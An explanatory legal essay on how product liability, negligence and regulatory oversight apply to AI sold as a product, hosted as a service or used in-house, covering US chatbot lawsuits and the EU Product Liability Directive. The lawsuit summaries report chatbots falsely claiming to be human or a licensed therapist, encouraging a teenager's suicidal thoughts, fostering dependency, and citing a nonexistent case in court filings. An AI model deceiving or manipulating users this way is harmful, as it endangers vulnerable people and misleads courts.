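# How liability and oversight differ when AI is sold as a product, offered as a service or used in-house

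## Three ways to put an AI system to use, and the law that meets each

A company that builds an artificial intelligence (AI) system can sell it as a product, offer it as a service, or run it in-house for its own purposes. The system's model, meaning the trained program that does the work, may be the same in each case, and so may the damage when it fails. But the form of deployment affects whether an injured person has anyone to sue, how much that person must prove, and whether any public authority learns that the system exists.

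Most of this law is older than AI. Judges and legislators designed it for goods made in factories and sold in shops, and their successors must now apply it to software that may involve neither a factory nor a shop. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, China, Japan and South Korea set different legal boundaries, but all six use the same few kinds of legal claim and methods of supervision, under different names.

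### Product, service and in-house use

When an AI system is sold as a product, the developer gives the customer a copy and the customer runs it. A hospital that installs a diagnostic program on its own machines has bought a product in the everyday sense, though American courts and EU legislators each have their own tests for what counts as one.

AI can be offered as a service in two ways. Hosted software runs on the supplier's computers, and customers use it over the internet, through an app or a programming interface (API) that lets their own programs send it requests. In a finished-work service, the developer runs the AI and sells only the result, such as a report or a code audit. The client may never use the system or learn which one the developer used.

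In-house deployment is the use of a system only within the organisation that developed it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it similarly in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) treat a tool as in development while engineers are still building it, and as deployed once it performs tasks and generates value. In-house use is already extensive. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them.

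In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object to the word "only" because it leaves out models that do safety-critical work inside a company while customers also use them. OpenAI's researchers, for example, used its coding agent Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Charnock and colleagues would define internal deployment by the task (AI research, generating training data, maintaining core infrastructure) and keep the term "unreleased models" for those that outsiders cannot access.

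The broader definition of in-house use, which includes models that also have outside customers, is better for anyone worried about what a model might do with access to a training pipeline, because having customers does not reduce that risk. For liability, and for any rule that starts at market entry, it matters a great deal whether the use is exclusively in-house, because without a customer there is no sale and usually no contract. The narrower definition therefore suits a legal comparison, provided the three forms are understood to describe particular uses of a model and not the model itself, since one model can take several forms at once.

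Real offerings often mix the three. Customers install Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code on their own computers, the installed program sends its requests to a hosted model, and Anthropic can also use the tool on its own code. Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is harder to classify. Musk wrote that Grok would read every post on his social network, over 100 million items a day, to match users with content. Kwon and Casper count that as internal use, but it also looks much like a service because the results continuously reach the public.

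### One developer, five choices

Suppose a developer has a model that is good at writing and repairing software. The developer could put it to use in five ways.

| Form | What happens | Who runs the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Installed software | A hospital buys a copy and runs it on its own computers | The customer | Offer updates |
| (b) Hosted software | The hospital's programmers send code to the model over the internet | The developer | Change it, watch its use, switch it off |
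| (c) Finished-work service | The hospital sends in its code and gets back a repaired version | The developer | All of that, while the client sees only the result |
| (d) In-house deployment | The developer's own engineers use the model on the developer's own code | The developer | All of that, with no outside users |
| (e) Downloadable weights | Anyone can copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and run them | Whoever downloads them | Publish a newer version |

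Downloadable weights resemble a product in that the user receives a copy, though often without paying for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that developers cannot take weights back once they are released, which limits what anyone can do after discovering that a model is dangerous.

### Liability: paying for harm after it happens

The law controls these uses through liability, which makes someone pay after harm has occurred, and oversight, which lets a public authority check an activity before it starts or while it is under way, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Liability rests on four main grounds, all of which developed long before AI.

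Breach of contract is the narrowest basis for liability. A party that breaks its promise owes the other party for the loss, usually whether or not it was careless. People outside the contract mostly get nothing. Cardozo (1916), writing for New York's highest court in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, described the old English case of *Winterbottom v. Wright*. The defendant had agreed to provide a coach for carrying the mail, and it broke down because of hidden defects. The English court refused damages to a man hurt in the breakdown, who had no contract with the supplier.

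A person can sue for negligence without having a contract with the defendant. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused the harm. Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was riding in it when the spokes of a wooden wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and skipped an inspection that could have found the bad wood. If Buick had owed a duty only to its immediate buyer, the dealer, MacPherson would have lost. Judge Cardozo observed that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car, and held that a manufacturer that can foresee danger to others must take care "irrespective of contract".

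Under strict product liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. In 1957, a piece of wood flew out of William Greenman's Shopsmith, a combination saw, drill and lathe that his wife had given him, and struck him on the forehead. His experts blamed inadequate set screws. The manufacturer argued that he had given notice of his warranty claim too late. Traynor (1963), in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc*, refused to apply the notice rule, which was written for buyers and sellers, to an injured man who had never dealt with the manufacturer. The California Supreme Court also held that a manufacturer is liable when it places an article on the market knowing that people will use it without checking for defects, and a defect then injures someone. Greenman had to prove the defect and the injury it caused, but he did not need a contract with the manufacturer.

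Strict products liability in American law is now less strict than its name suggests. CALI's casebook chapter *Strict Products Liability* notes that much of the field eventually returned to a negligence standard, with exceptions for manufacturing defects (one item that came out wrong), express promises about the product, and some states' own rules. A software fault is usually a design defect, because copies of a program are normally identical and share the same fault. Courts are most likely to ask whether the maker behaved reasonably when the defect is in the design.

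Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong. If a delivery driver on his round carelessly hits a cyclist, the cyclist can recover from the driver's employer, even if the employer chose and trained the driver carefully. The cyclist still has to show that the driver was at fault and was doing the employer's work. Because vicarious liability does not depend on a sale, it is an obvious candidate for harm from in-house AI. But the doctrine requires the wrongdoer to be a legal person, which an AI system is not.

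### Why so much came to depend on a sale

Traynor had set out his reasons nineteen years before the Shopsmith case, in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when the fourth one burst in her hand and cut nerves and muscles in her thumb and palm. Workers' compensation paid her $42.60, according to New York University's account of the case, and a jury then awarded her $2,900. She could not say what the bottler had done wrong. Gibson (1944), writing for the majority of the California Supreme Court, upheld the award anyway by allowing the jury to infer negligence. The bottler alone had filled and inspected the bottle, and sound bottles do not ordinarily explode when handled carefully.

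Traynor agreed with the result in *Escola* but thought the reasoning was needlessly indirect. Mass production had separated makers from users. Manufacturing methods were often secret, and ordinary people had neither the means nor the skill to judge whether a product was sound, so an injured person could hardly contradict a company's evidence about its own factory. The injury could ruin her, while the manufacturer could insure against the risk and spread the cost across everyone who bought the product. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly describes strict liability as a way to accommodate claimants who struggled to prove that a manufacturer had been negligent.

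The sale was a convenient trigger for this kind of liability. It identified a defendant, the firm that had put the product on the market, and gave that firm a price through which it could recover the cost of injuries. It also fixed the moment at which to judge the product. Gibson asked whether the bottle was already defective when it left the bottler's control, and Traynor would have excluded injuries that nobody could trace to the product as it reached the market.

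### Oversight: checking before anyone is hurt

Before any harm occurs, a regulator can require a developer to document how it built a system, test it before use, report serious incidents, or admit inspectors. In some industries, oversight starts well before any sale. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must send regulators their trial protocols and results before and during testing. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Apollo Research, found that authorities in chemistry, biology and aviation also restrict dangerous work before products are released, or regardless of release.

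AI rules have mostly followed the model of consumer goods regulation. Kwon and Casper trace gaps in the rules to assumptions from that model: that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from use outside the company, and that duties begin when a system enters the market. One exception is EU law, which has a separate term for a system's first use, and this can include use by its own maker.

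Whether it matters that a system escapes oversight depends on how well liability alone would prevent harm. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) compares liability with regulation using the example of a restaurant deciding whether to install sprinklers. They cost $2,000 and cut the long-term risk of fire from 4% to 1%. A fire would do $100,000 of harm, so the sprinklers prevent $3,000 of expected harm, which is more than they cost. Suppose it costs $500 to verify that a restaurant has them. A regulator that checks every restaurant spends $500 on each. A court checks only after a fire, which happens 1% of the time once the sprinklers are in, so its average cost is $5 per restaurant. The threat of a lawsuit is still enough to make installing sprinklers worthwhile, because a restaurant without them faces $4,000 in expected damages.

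The comparison assumes that every fire leads to a lawsuit and that every restaurant can pay. On the same figures, if fewer than half of fires led to a suit, the expected bill would fall below $2,000 and the restaurant would save money by leaving the sprinklers out. A restaurant with less than $50,000 to lose would also save money by leaving them out. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) named both weaknesses among the factors that should decide between liability and regulation, along with administrative cost and who knows more about the risk. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concluded that using both is generally best.

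Harm from in-house AI is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, because someone harmed by a system that no outsider knows about may never suspect that AI was involved. But a regulator also starts with little knowledge, and the developer knows far more than either the regulator or the person harmed. Neither liability nor oversight looks adequate alone here, and the case for overseeing in-house AI is probably stronger than the case for overseeing restaurants.

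### Where software strains the scheme

Installed software fits the old pattern fairly well. Hosted software never leaves the developer's control the way a bottle leaves the plant. The developer can change the model overnight, so the version that caused the harm may no longer exist by the time anyone sues. Traynor's reasons for strict liability apply at least as strongly here, since customers can inspect a hosted model even less than a bottle and their fees let the developer spread the cost. But it is harder to identify an article that the developer has placed on the market.

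When an organization uses an AI system in-house, there is no sale, but a stranger harmed by the system is in as bad a position as Gladys Escola was. When a developer releases model weights for free, people can examine a copy, but there is no purchase price that could cover the cost of injuries.

Lawyers have responded by arguing over whether AI is a product or a service. Frances Green and Bryan Hahm of the law firm Epstein Becker Green explain that courts ask whether a product was defective, while for a service they ask whether the people behind it took reasonable care, which is friendlier to defendants. They advise assuming for now that AI is both. *Acting with AI* (2026) would divide cases by what the system was doing. Ordinary product law should govern where the system worked as a bounded instrument with a defect, but courts would need other doctrines where the harm grew out of sustained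 joint planning between a person and an AI system.

Traynor considered it settled product law that a manufacturer may not define the scope of its own responsibility for defective goods, though he had warranty terms in mind. Under either approach, a developer that can choose among five deployment forms may regain some of that power without relying on such terms.

### Four questions for each form

Suppose the example model introduces an error into a hospital's drug-dosing program. A patient receives the wrong dose, and the hospital closes a ward for a week.

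Who can sue depends partly on who has a contract with the developer. The hospital has one if it bought the software, subscribed to it or commissioned the repair. The patient almost certainly does not. If the model was being used in-house and caused the harm by disrupting a network that the hospital also used, the hospital may not have a contract either.

Someone who brings a claim over an AI system may have to prove a broken promise, a defect, or carelessness by the developer or one of its employees. Each requires different evidence, and the developer holds most of it.

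Negligence and product liability exist to cover harm like the patient's injury. The hospital's lost income may be pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts often refuse to award damages for this kind of loss unless the claim is in contract, and the contract may cap the amount.

How closely outsiders can inspect an AI system depends on how it is used. A buyer of installed software can test its copy, and anyone can examine downloadable weights. A subscriber to hosted software can only probe it from outside, and the client of a finished-work service sees only the result, such as a piece of repaired code. A lawsuit can force a developer to hand over documents, but only after someone has worked out whom to sue. Systems used outside the developer's company also leave evidence in user reports, press coverage and independent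 research. Kwon and Casper find that regulators have no such evidence for in-house systems and cannot independently establish which ones exist.

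## When American courts treat AI as a product

An American court will hear a negligence claim against an AI developer whether the system is a product or a service, but a claimant suing under strict product liability must first persuade the court that the system is a product. Congress has not settled whether AI is a product, so judges work from state case law and the Restatements of Torts. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, writes the Restatements to set out the rules as it understands them, and state courts often adopt its wording.

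### What counts as a product

Section 402A of the Second Restatement (1965) gave Traynor's rule from *Greenman* its standard form. Anyone who "sells any product" in a defective condition that makes it unreasonably dangerous is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes to people or property. The rule applies only if the seller is in the business of selling such products and the product reaches the user without substantial change.

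Section 19 of the Third Restatement (1998) defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count when the context of their distribution and use is close enough to that of tangible goods. Services do not count, even when sold commercially. Morgan Mitruka of the California Constitution Center explains in SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* that services are rarely mass-produced and that the customer usually deals directly with the provider, which makes negligence easier to prove. Software is hard to classify because it is mass-produced but intangible. Courts have typically viewed it as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), published by the University of Minnesota's law journals.

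In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to hold the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* strictly liable after two people relied on the book to choose wild mushrooms to eat and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. The judges considered the physical book a product but not the ideas in it, partly because they feared that strict liability for ideas would deter people from publishing. They distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, much like a compass. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

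A California appeals court came close to that position in *Hardin v. PDX* (2014). As Mitruka describes it, the court let a claim continue on the theory that the defective product was a computer program rather than the information it produced. By this reasoning, the faulty dosing code from the hospital example seems to resemble a chart, since the hospital's computers execute the code and nobody reads it for its ideas. A chatbot's conversation is harder to classify because people read it for its ideas, but it is also the output of a machine that somebody designed.

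### Proving that a chatbot's design is defective

California recognises two tests for a design defect, both from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The risk-benefit test (often called risk-utility elsewhere) weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, considering whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The Third Restatement sets a heavier burden for claimants, who must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

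The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, rely on the consumer-expectations test in their suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A California appeals court applied this test to a car in *Harcourt v. Tesla* (2026), asking whether its design fell below the "commonly accepted minimum safety assumptions" of ordinary consumers. People disagree about much of what a chatbot should do, but very few would accept one that encourages a child's suicidal thoughts, so a claimant who can prove such a conversation probably has a workable argument under the test.

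The risk-benefit test requires more detail. Say a chatbot's developer trained it to be agreeable, and it keeps affirming a user who is in despair. Agreeableness has benefits, since users like it and it keeps ordinary conversations going. The claimant would propose an alternative design. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defence side, lists flat refusals to produce self-harm content and automatic disengagement in a crisis as two that plaintiffs favour. The developer would answer that a blunt cutoff also blocks nurses and novelists, and may leave a lonely person without support during a crisis. A jury would then have to decide whether the safer version was worth those drawbacks.

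The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers cannot explain at a precise level why a language model chooses one word over another. A claimant may therefore be unable to identify the part of the model that needed a different design, which is a serious obstacle to a claim that the developer should have trained it differently. This matters less when the missing safeguard is outside the model, such as an age check or a limit on session length, because experts can describe and test those safeguards without explaining the model's output.

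### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading American decision on whether a chatbot is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the federal district court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before trial, so she had to take the complaint's allegations as true.

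According to the complaint, Sewell was 14 when he downloaded Character A.I., an app for talking to AI-generated characters. The characters stuttered, showed the dots that indicate someone is typing, and often insisted they were real people. One presented itself as a licensed therapist. Sewell became attached to characters modelled on *Game of Thrones*, paid $9.99 a month for the premium version, withdrew from his family and quit the basketball team. His own therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a character urged him to "come home".

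Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, and that its output was speech that users had a First Amendment right to receive. Conway rejected the service argument in part. As Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025) explain in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, she treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in its design, but not for claims arising from the ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained that the company gave the characters human mannerisms, did not confirm users' ages, and offered no way to exclude indecent content or report problems. Conway reasoned that the conversations may have done the harm, but that the alleged design defects had made them possible.

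Conway borrowed this approach from *Brookes v. Lyft*, a 2022 decision in which a Florida trial court treated the ride-hailing company's app as a product because the claim concerned the app's design. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) describes the result as a test based on where the alleged harm originates. Users could reach Character A.I. through a web browser as well as a phone app, and a missing age check is equally dangerous in both. Under Conway's reasoning, a developer should not escape product law merely by hosting the software.

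The division between design and expression is much less clear for a chatbot than for a book. A book's author supplies the ideas and a printer makes the object, but training a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, shapes both the content and the manner of its replies. A tendency to flatter, for example, is a design choice that reaches the user only as words. Conway did not have to resolve this. She allowed the company to assert its users' free-speech rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the characters to figures in video games and to people on social media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". A better-argued defence could still succeed in another court.

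The order also addressed Google's liability. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had built a language model called LaMDA at Google, which declined to release it publicly in 2021, citing its safety policies. The two men left and founded Character Technologies. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing and, in August 2024, agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehire both men. Garcia argued that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable only if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building the component into a product and this made the product defective.

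Conway held that using technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not have been enough to sustain the claim against Google. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. Those allegations were enough for the claim to continue. A separate claim that Google had aided and abetted the company's wrongdoing also continued, because the complaint described internal Google research on the dangers and computing services tailored to this one customer. This part of the decision suggests that a developer which helps build its model into another firm's app may share liability for the result, though one that only offers a standard service to all customers has a better defence.

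In July 2025 Conway refused permission for an immediate appeal, and Arnold & Porter report that the parties settled before the court reached the merits. So no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early victories like this may give plaintiffs false hope. Still, a claim that survives a motion to dismiss gives the claimant access to the company's documents and the company a reason to settle.

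### Judging social media feature by feature

*Garcia* followed a line of cases about addiction to social media. In 2023 the federal court in northern California that was handling those cases together examined each feature the plaintiffs challenged, and declined to decide whether Facebook, Instagram and the other platforms were products as a whole. It asked whether each feature resembled tangible property in how people use it or was closer to ideas and expression. Weak parental controls, missing limits on session length and filters that alter a user's face could all qualify as product defects.

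A California state court handling a parallel group of cases reached the opposite result the same year. It held that the platforms were services because they are intangible, and that neither design-defect test worked when every user had a different experience. The court compared applying product liability to fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". It preferred negligence law as more adaptable and let the negligence claims continue.

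This ruling determined what the first jury could consider. In March 2026, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that had harmed a young user. The product claims never reached the jury, as Mitruka notes. Epstein Becker Green called the verdict the first time a jury had applied product liability logic to an algorithm, but that is true only in the loose sense that the jury examined design choices. The verdict is better evidence that plaintiffs can win without the product label than that courts have accepted that label.

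Other courts are divided too. In *Neville v. Snap* (2024), parents alleged that Snapchat's design had helped dealers sell fentanyl to children who then died. The Los Angeles judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and refused to dismiss the product claims, because the Restatement's definition predated anything like Snapchat. A federal court applying California law had already dismissed product claims against the same app with little discussion. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), another California judge thought Facebook was "more akin to a service than a product" but left open whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. Two California courts have held that Uber's app mainly provides a transport service, while a federal court has held that it is a product.

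These outcomes depend heavily on how a lawyer describes what went wrong. If the complaint is about Facebook as a whole, the company can answer that Facebook connects people, which sounds like a service. A complaint about a feature that every user receives in the same form sounds more like one about a badly designed switch. Plaintiffs also have reason to focus on features because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from many claims over content that other people post, and a claim about the company's own design is more likely to avoid that shield.

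### The ChatGPT cases

The largest test of these ideas is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), now in San Francisco. Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of twelve suits against OpenAI on 3 February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous and fostered dependency, and that OpenAI released it without reasonable safety testing. In their petition, they blame features including a persistent memory of intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, a tendency to mirror and affirm users' emotions, and pressure to keep the conversation going.

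OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, plaintiffs in two of the suits, opposed it. Murphy stayed all twelve cases until a trial judge was in place, which also halted any motions to dismiss. He did not rule on the merits, and no ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product appears to have followed.

The plaintiffs had asked for coordination under the name "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation", but the court chose "Product Liability Cases". McWaters and Stubblefield read too much into that choice when they call it further evidence that judges are willing to accept the product liability theory. In its filings in the proceeding, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service", as the National Law Review points out, and the judge will have to address that argument whatever the name.

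*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits against the company in San Francisco on 14 October and expect them to join the coordinated proceeding. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own courts the same day, as Florida had done in June. The eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Laws against misleading consumers generally cover services as well as goods, so this accusation should not depend on whether ChatGPT counts as a product.

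OpenAI has made its service argument most directly in Florida, where victims and relatives have sued over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss three suits, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product, "much less a defective one". Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes an earlier motion, in which OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The two arguments are connected because, if ChatGPT is a service, the plaintiffs must rely on negligence, which requires a duty.

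The plaintiffs in San Francisco told the court in late 2025 that there was a "paucity of appellate authority" on harm from chatbots, and no appellate court appears to have decided since then whether a chatbot is a product. The lack of appellate rulings matters particularly in California, where written trial-court rulings have no precedential value, as a San Diego judge noted in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), so the next California judge is free to follow the *Neville* decision, the social media ruling or neither.

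### When nobody is physically hurt

A court that accepts that AI is a product may still dismiss a claim because of the type of harm. In *De Leon v. DraftKings* (December 2025), a federal judge in New York dismissed claims that an online gambling company had designed its platform to be addictive. According to Arnold & Porter, the plaintiff had focused on design, as the social media plaintiffs did, but New York law requires a physical injury for product liability. Most of the people who petitioned to coordinate the ChatGPT cases are relatives of someone who died. Three petitioners, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, sued over harm to themselves and would have to show physical injury under a rule like New York's.

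*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in a federal court in Illinois in March 2026, involves only money. A person without a lawyer used ChatGPT to litigate against Nippon Life, an insurer. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) reports that the insurer wants to recover the cost of dealing with meritless filings, at least one of which cited a case that does not exist. The insurer accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence. It notes in its complaint that ChatGPT scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, a passing mark, but has no licence to practise in any state.

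Epstein Becker Green treats Nippon's suit as an example of AI under a service approach, in which a court would compare ChatGPT's conduct with professional standards. Nippon had good reason to plead it that way, because section 402A covers physical harm and Nippon's loss is purely financial. But the service theory also has problems, because professionals usually owe their duties of care to clients, and Nippon was in effect ChatGPT's target rather than its client. The case was still at an early stage in April.

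### The case for each label

Mitruka makes the best argument for calling such software a product by returning to Traynor's reasons for strict liability, which apply equally to a company that releases one system to millions of strangers. The usual reasons for exempting services don't apply, because no professional exercises judgment for each customer and the customer has no real relationship with anyone at the company. California courts have already extended strict liability to electricity and to Amazon's marketplace on similar grounds.

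The main objection is that users do not all receive the same thing. Mitruka answers that a social media feed varies but the underlying system does not, just as a hammer remains a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture. This answer is weaker for chatbots because the harm often comes from the individual reply, which is the part that varies. A plaintiff can still win by tracing the reply to a general feature of the chatbot, as Garcia tried to do, but must prove that link with evidence about one person and one conversation.

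Treating AI as a service, however, has a practical attraction. Negligence law already covers careless design, doesn't require courts to decide what a "thing" is, and has produced a verdict against two of the world's largest technology companies. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois HB5044, the Chatbot Liability Act* (2026) argues along similar lines for the technology industry that existing fraud and negligence laws can deal with bad actors without punishing responsible developers. The reply is Traynor's point that the company holds the evidence of what it did wrong. The thousands of claimants in the litigation that produced *K.G.M.* could share the cost of finding that evidence, but a single patient with a wrong prescription could not.

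The effect of classifying AI as a product varies by state. Where courts require proof of a reasonable alternative design, a strict liability claim over software resembles a negligence claim, so the classification may change little. In California, it can shift the burden of proof to the developer. Elsewhere, its main benefit to plaintiffs may be that they can hold component suppliers and sellers liable without proving that each was careless, and can avoid a preliminary dispute over whether the defendant owed a duty of care. The arguments for strict liability are strong when a consumer app injures its user, but weaker when a business that negotiated for its software loses only money, because it could have bargained for protection.

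Whether product law covers an AI system depends partly on how it is deployed. Installed software is the most likely to count as a product, since the customer receives a copy. Hosted software with its own app qualifies if the judge finds *Garcia* persuasive. A bare API is less certain to qualify because the customer writes the app and the developer supplies only the model, though the component theory that the *Garcia* court applied to Google might cover it. A finished-work service looks like the commercial service that section 19 excludes. An in-house system meets neither definition, because its owner doesn't sell it or distribute it commercially.

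### Bills that would settle the question

Legislators could settle whether AI is a product by defining it as one, as the EU has done for software in general. In September 2025, Whitford's *US bill aims to establish that product liability law covers AI systems* reported on the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill to do this sponsored by Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois. The bill would allow claims against developers and deployers for negligent design, failure to warn and strict liability. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds that it would cover deployers who substantially alter or misuse a system. The bill was still a proposal in March 2026, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it since.

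A more recent New Jersey bill, A5607, would expressly subject chatbots to product liability claims. Supporters say it follows a model text from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* reports that a member introduced the bill in the state Assembly on 5 October 2026, and that a committee approved it on 19 October and sent it to the Appropriations Committee. It would still have to pass both houses and get the governor's signature.

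Illinois legislators have considered a stricter version. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), a provider would be liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if it had taken all reasonable care and had no contract with that user. The official synopsis includes no requirement to prove a defect. If the final text matched the synopsis, claimants would not have to argue about alternative designs, and developers' liability would be closer to an insurer's than to an ordinary manufacturer's.

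*NY Bill Would Expand Liability For Chatbot Operators* (Keckley, 2026) describes a New York bill that would make owners and operators liable when a chatbot gives advice that the law reserves for licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers. The bill focuses on the service the chatbot provides, so liability would not depend on whether the chatbot is a product. It would cover something like the professional failing that Nippon Life alleges.

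The state bills respond to chatbots that talk to the public, which limits their reach. The Illinois duty is owed to users, so it might not help people shot by someone who had used a chatbot to plan the attack. A law about chatbot providers would also do little for the patient in the hospital example if the developer had repaired the dosing program itself and delivered only the code.

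## How European product liability law treats hosted and in-house software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software, including AI, as a product and holds its maker strictly liable when a defect in it injures someone. American legislators are still debating whether AI is a product. The Directive replaces a 1985 law that did not mention software. It applies from 9 December 2026 through national laws, which generally may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the EU text.

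### Software counts however the customer gets it

The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) defines products in Article 4 as all movable things, explicitly including software, electricity and raw materials. Recital 13, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the law, applies strict liability to software "irrespective of the mode of its supply or usage", whether it is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or comes by subscription. The recital lists AI systems as an example of software and treats their providers as manufacturers.

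Recitals do not bind courts as articles do, but European judges use them to interpret the articles, and nothing in Article 4 supports a different reading. A hospital whose programmers send code to a hosted model is therefore using a product, just as if it had installed a copy. The ruling in *Garcia* was narrower because the judge separated an app's design from the ideas in it.

The Directive also covers a model that another firm builds into its own app through an API, because a component can be intangible. If a component is defective, its maker is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, provided that the maker of the finished product integrated the component or agreed to its integration. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company.

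A digital service also counts as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The recitals cite live traffic data for a navigation system and a voice assistant that controls other devices. Internet access does not count. The German government's bill to implement the Directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), describes a self-driving car that crashes because its navigation service has failed. Both the carmaker and the navigation company are liable if the carmaker had agreed to the connection.

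A heading in the German collection *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* describes liability for software as service liability "through the back door". That seems a fair description of how the Directive treats hosted software, except that the legislators did this openly.

### What stays outside

Information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of media files or e-books. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken this position in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, much as the Ninth Circuit had held for the mushroom encyclopedia.

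This leaves a version of the American problem for chatbots, which are software but give replies that look like information. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the developer can argue that the advice caused the harm, while the patient can argue that the program that generated it is defective. The patient probably has the better argument, because the recitals make manufacturers responsible for products designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour. But no court has yet applied the new rules to a chatbot.

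"Mere source code" is also excluded. Read literally, this would exempt a developer in the finished-work service who repairs the hospital's dosing program and sends back only code. But recital 13 distinguishes software by its capacity to cause damage when a computer executes it, and the hospital bought the code to run it. The exclusion makes more sense for code published to be read.

Services as such are also excluded, so a developer that sells a client a written report has not supplied a product. Repairs are exempt unless they substantially modify the product. If a developer rewrites someone else's program so heavily that its performance changes and it poses a new hazard the original maker had not foreseen, the developer becomes the manufacturer of the new version once it supplies it.

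The last exclusion covers free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into its own product, the company is liable for defects in it, not the volunteers who wrote it. A business that publishes model weights cannot count on the same protection, because supplying something for free can still be commercial. Giving away one model to attract customers to another is arguably commercial. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian software makers, suspects that the business context matters more than the fact that the software is free. The recitals also describe open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared, and a release of weights alone may not meet that description.

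### Who can claim, and for what

Only people, not companies, can claim, whether or not they bought or used the product. An insurer that has paid an injured person can take over the claim, and national law can let an organisation sue on behalf of many people.

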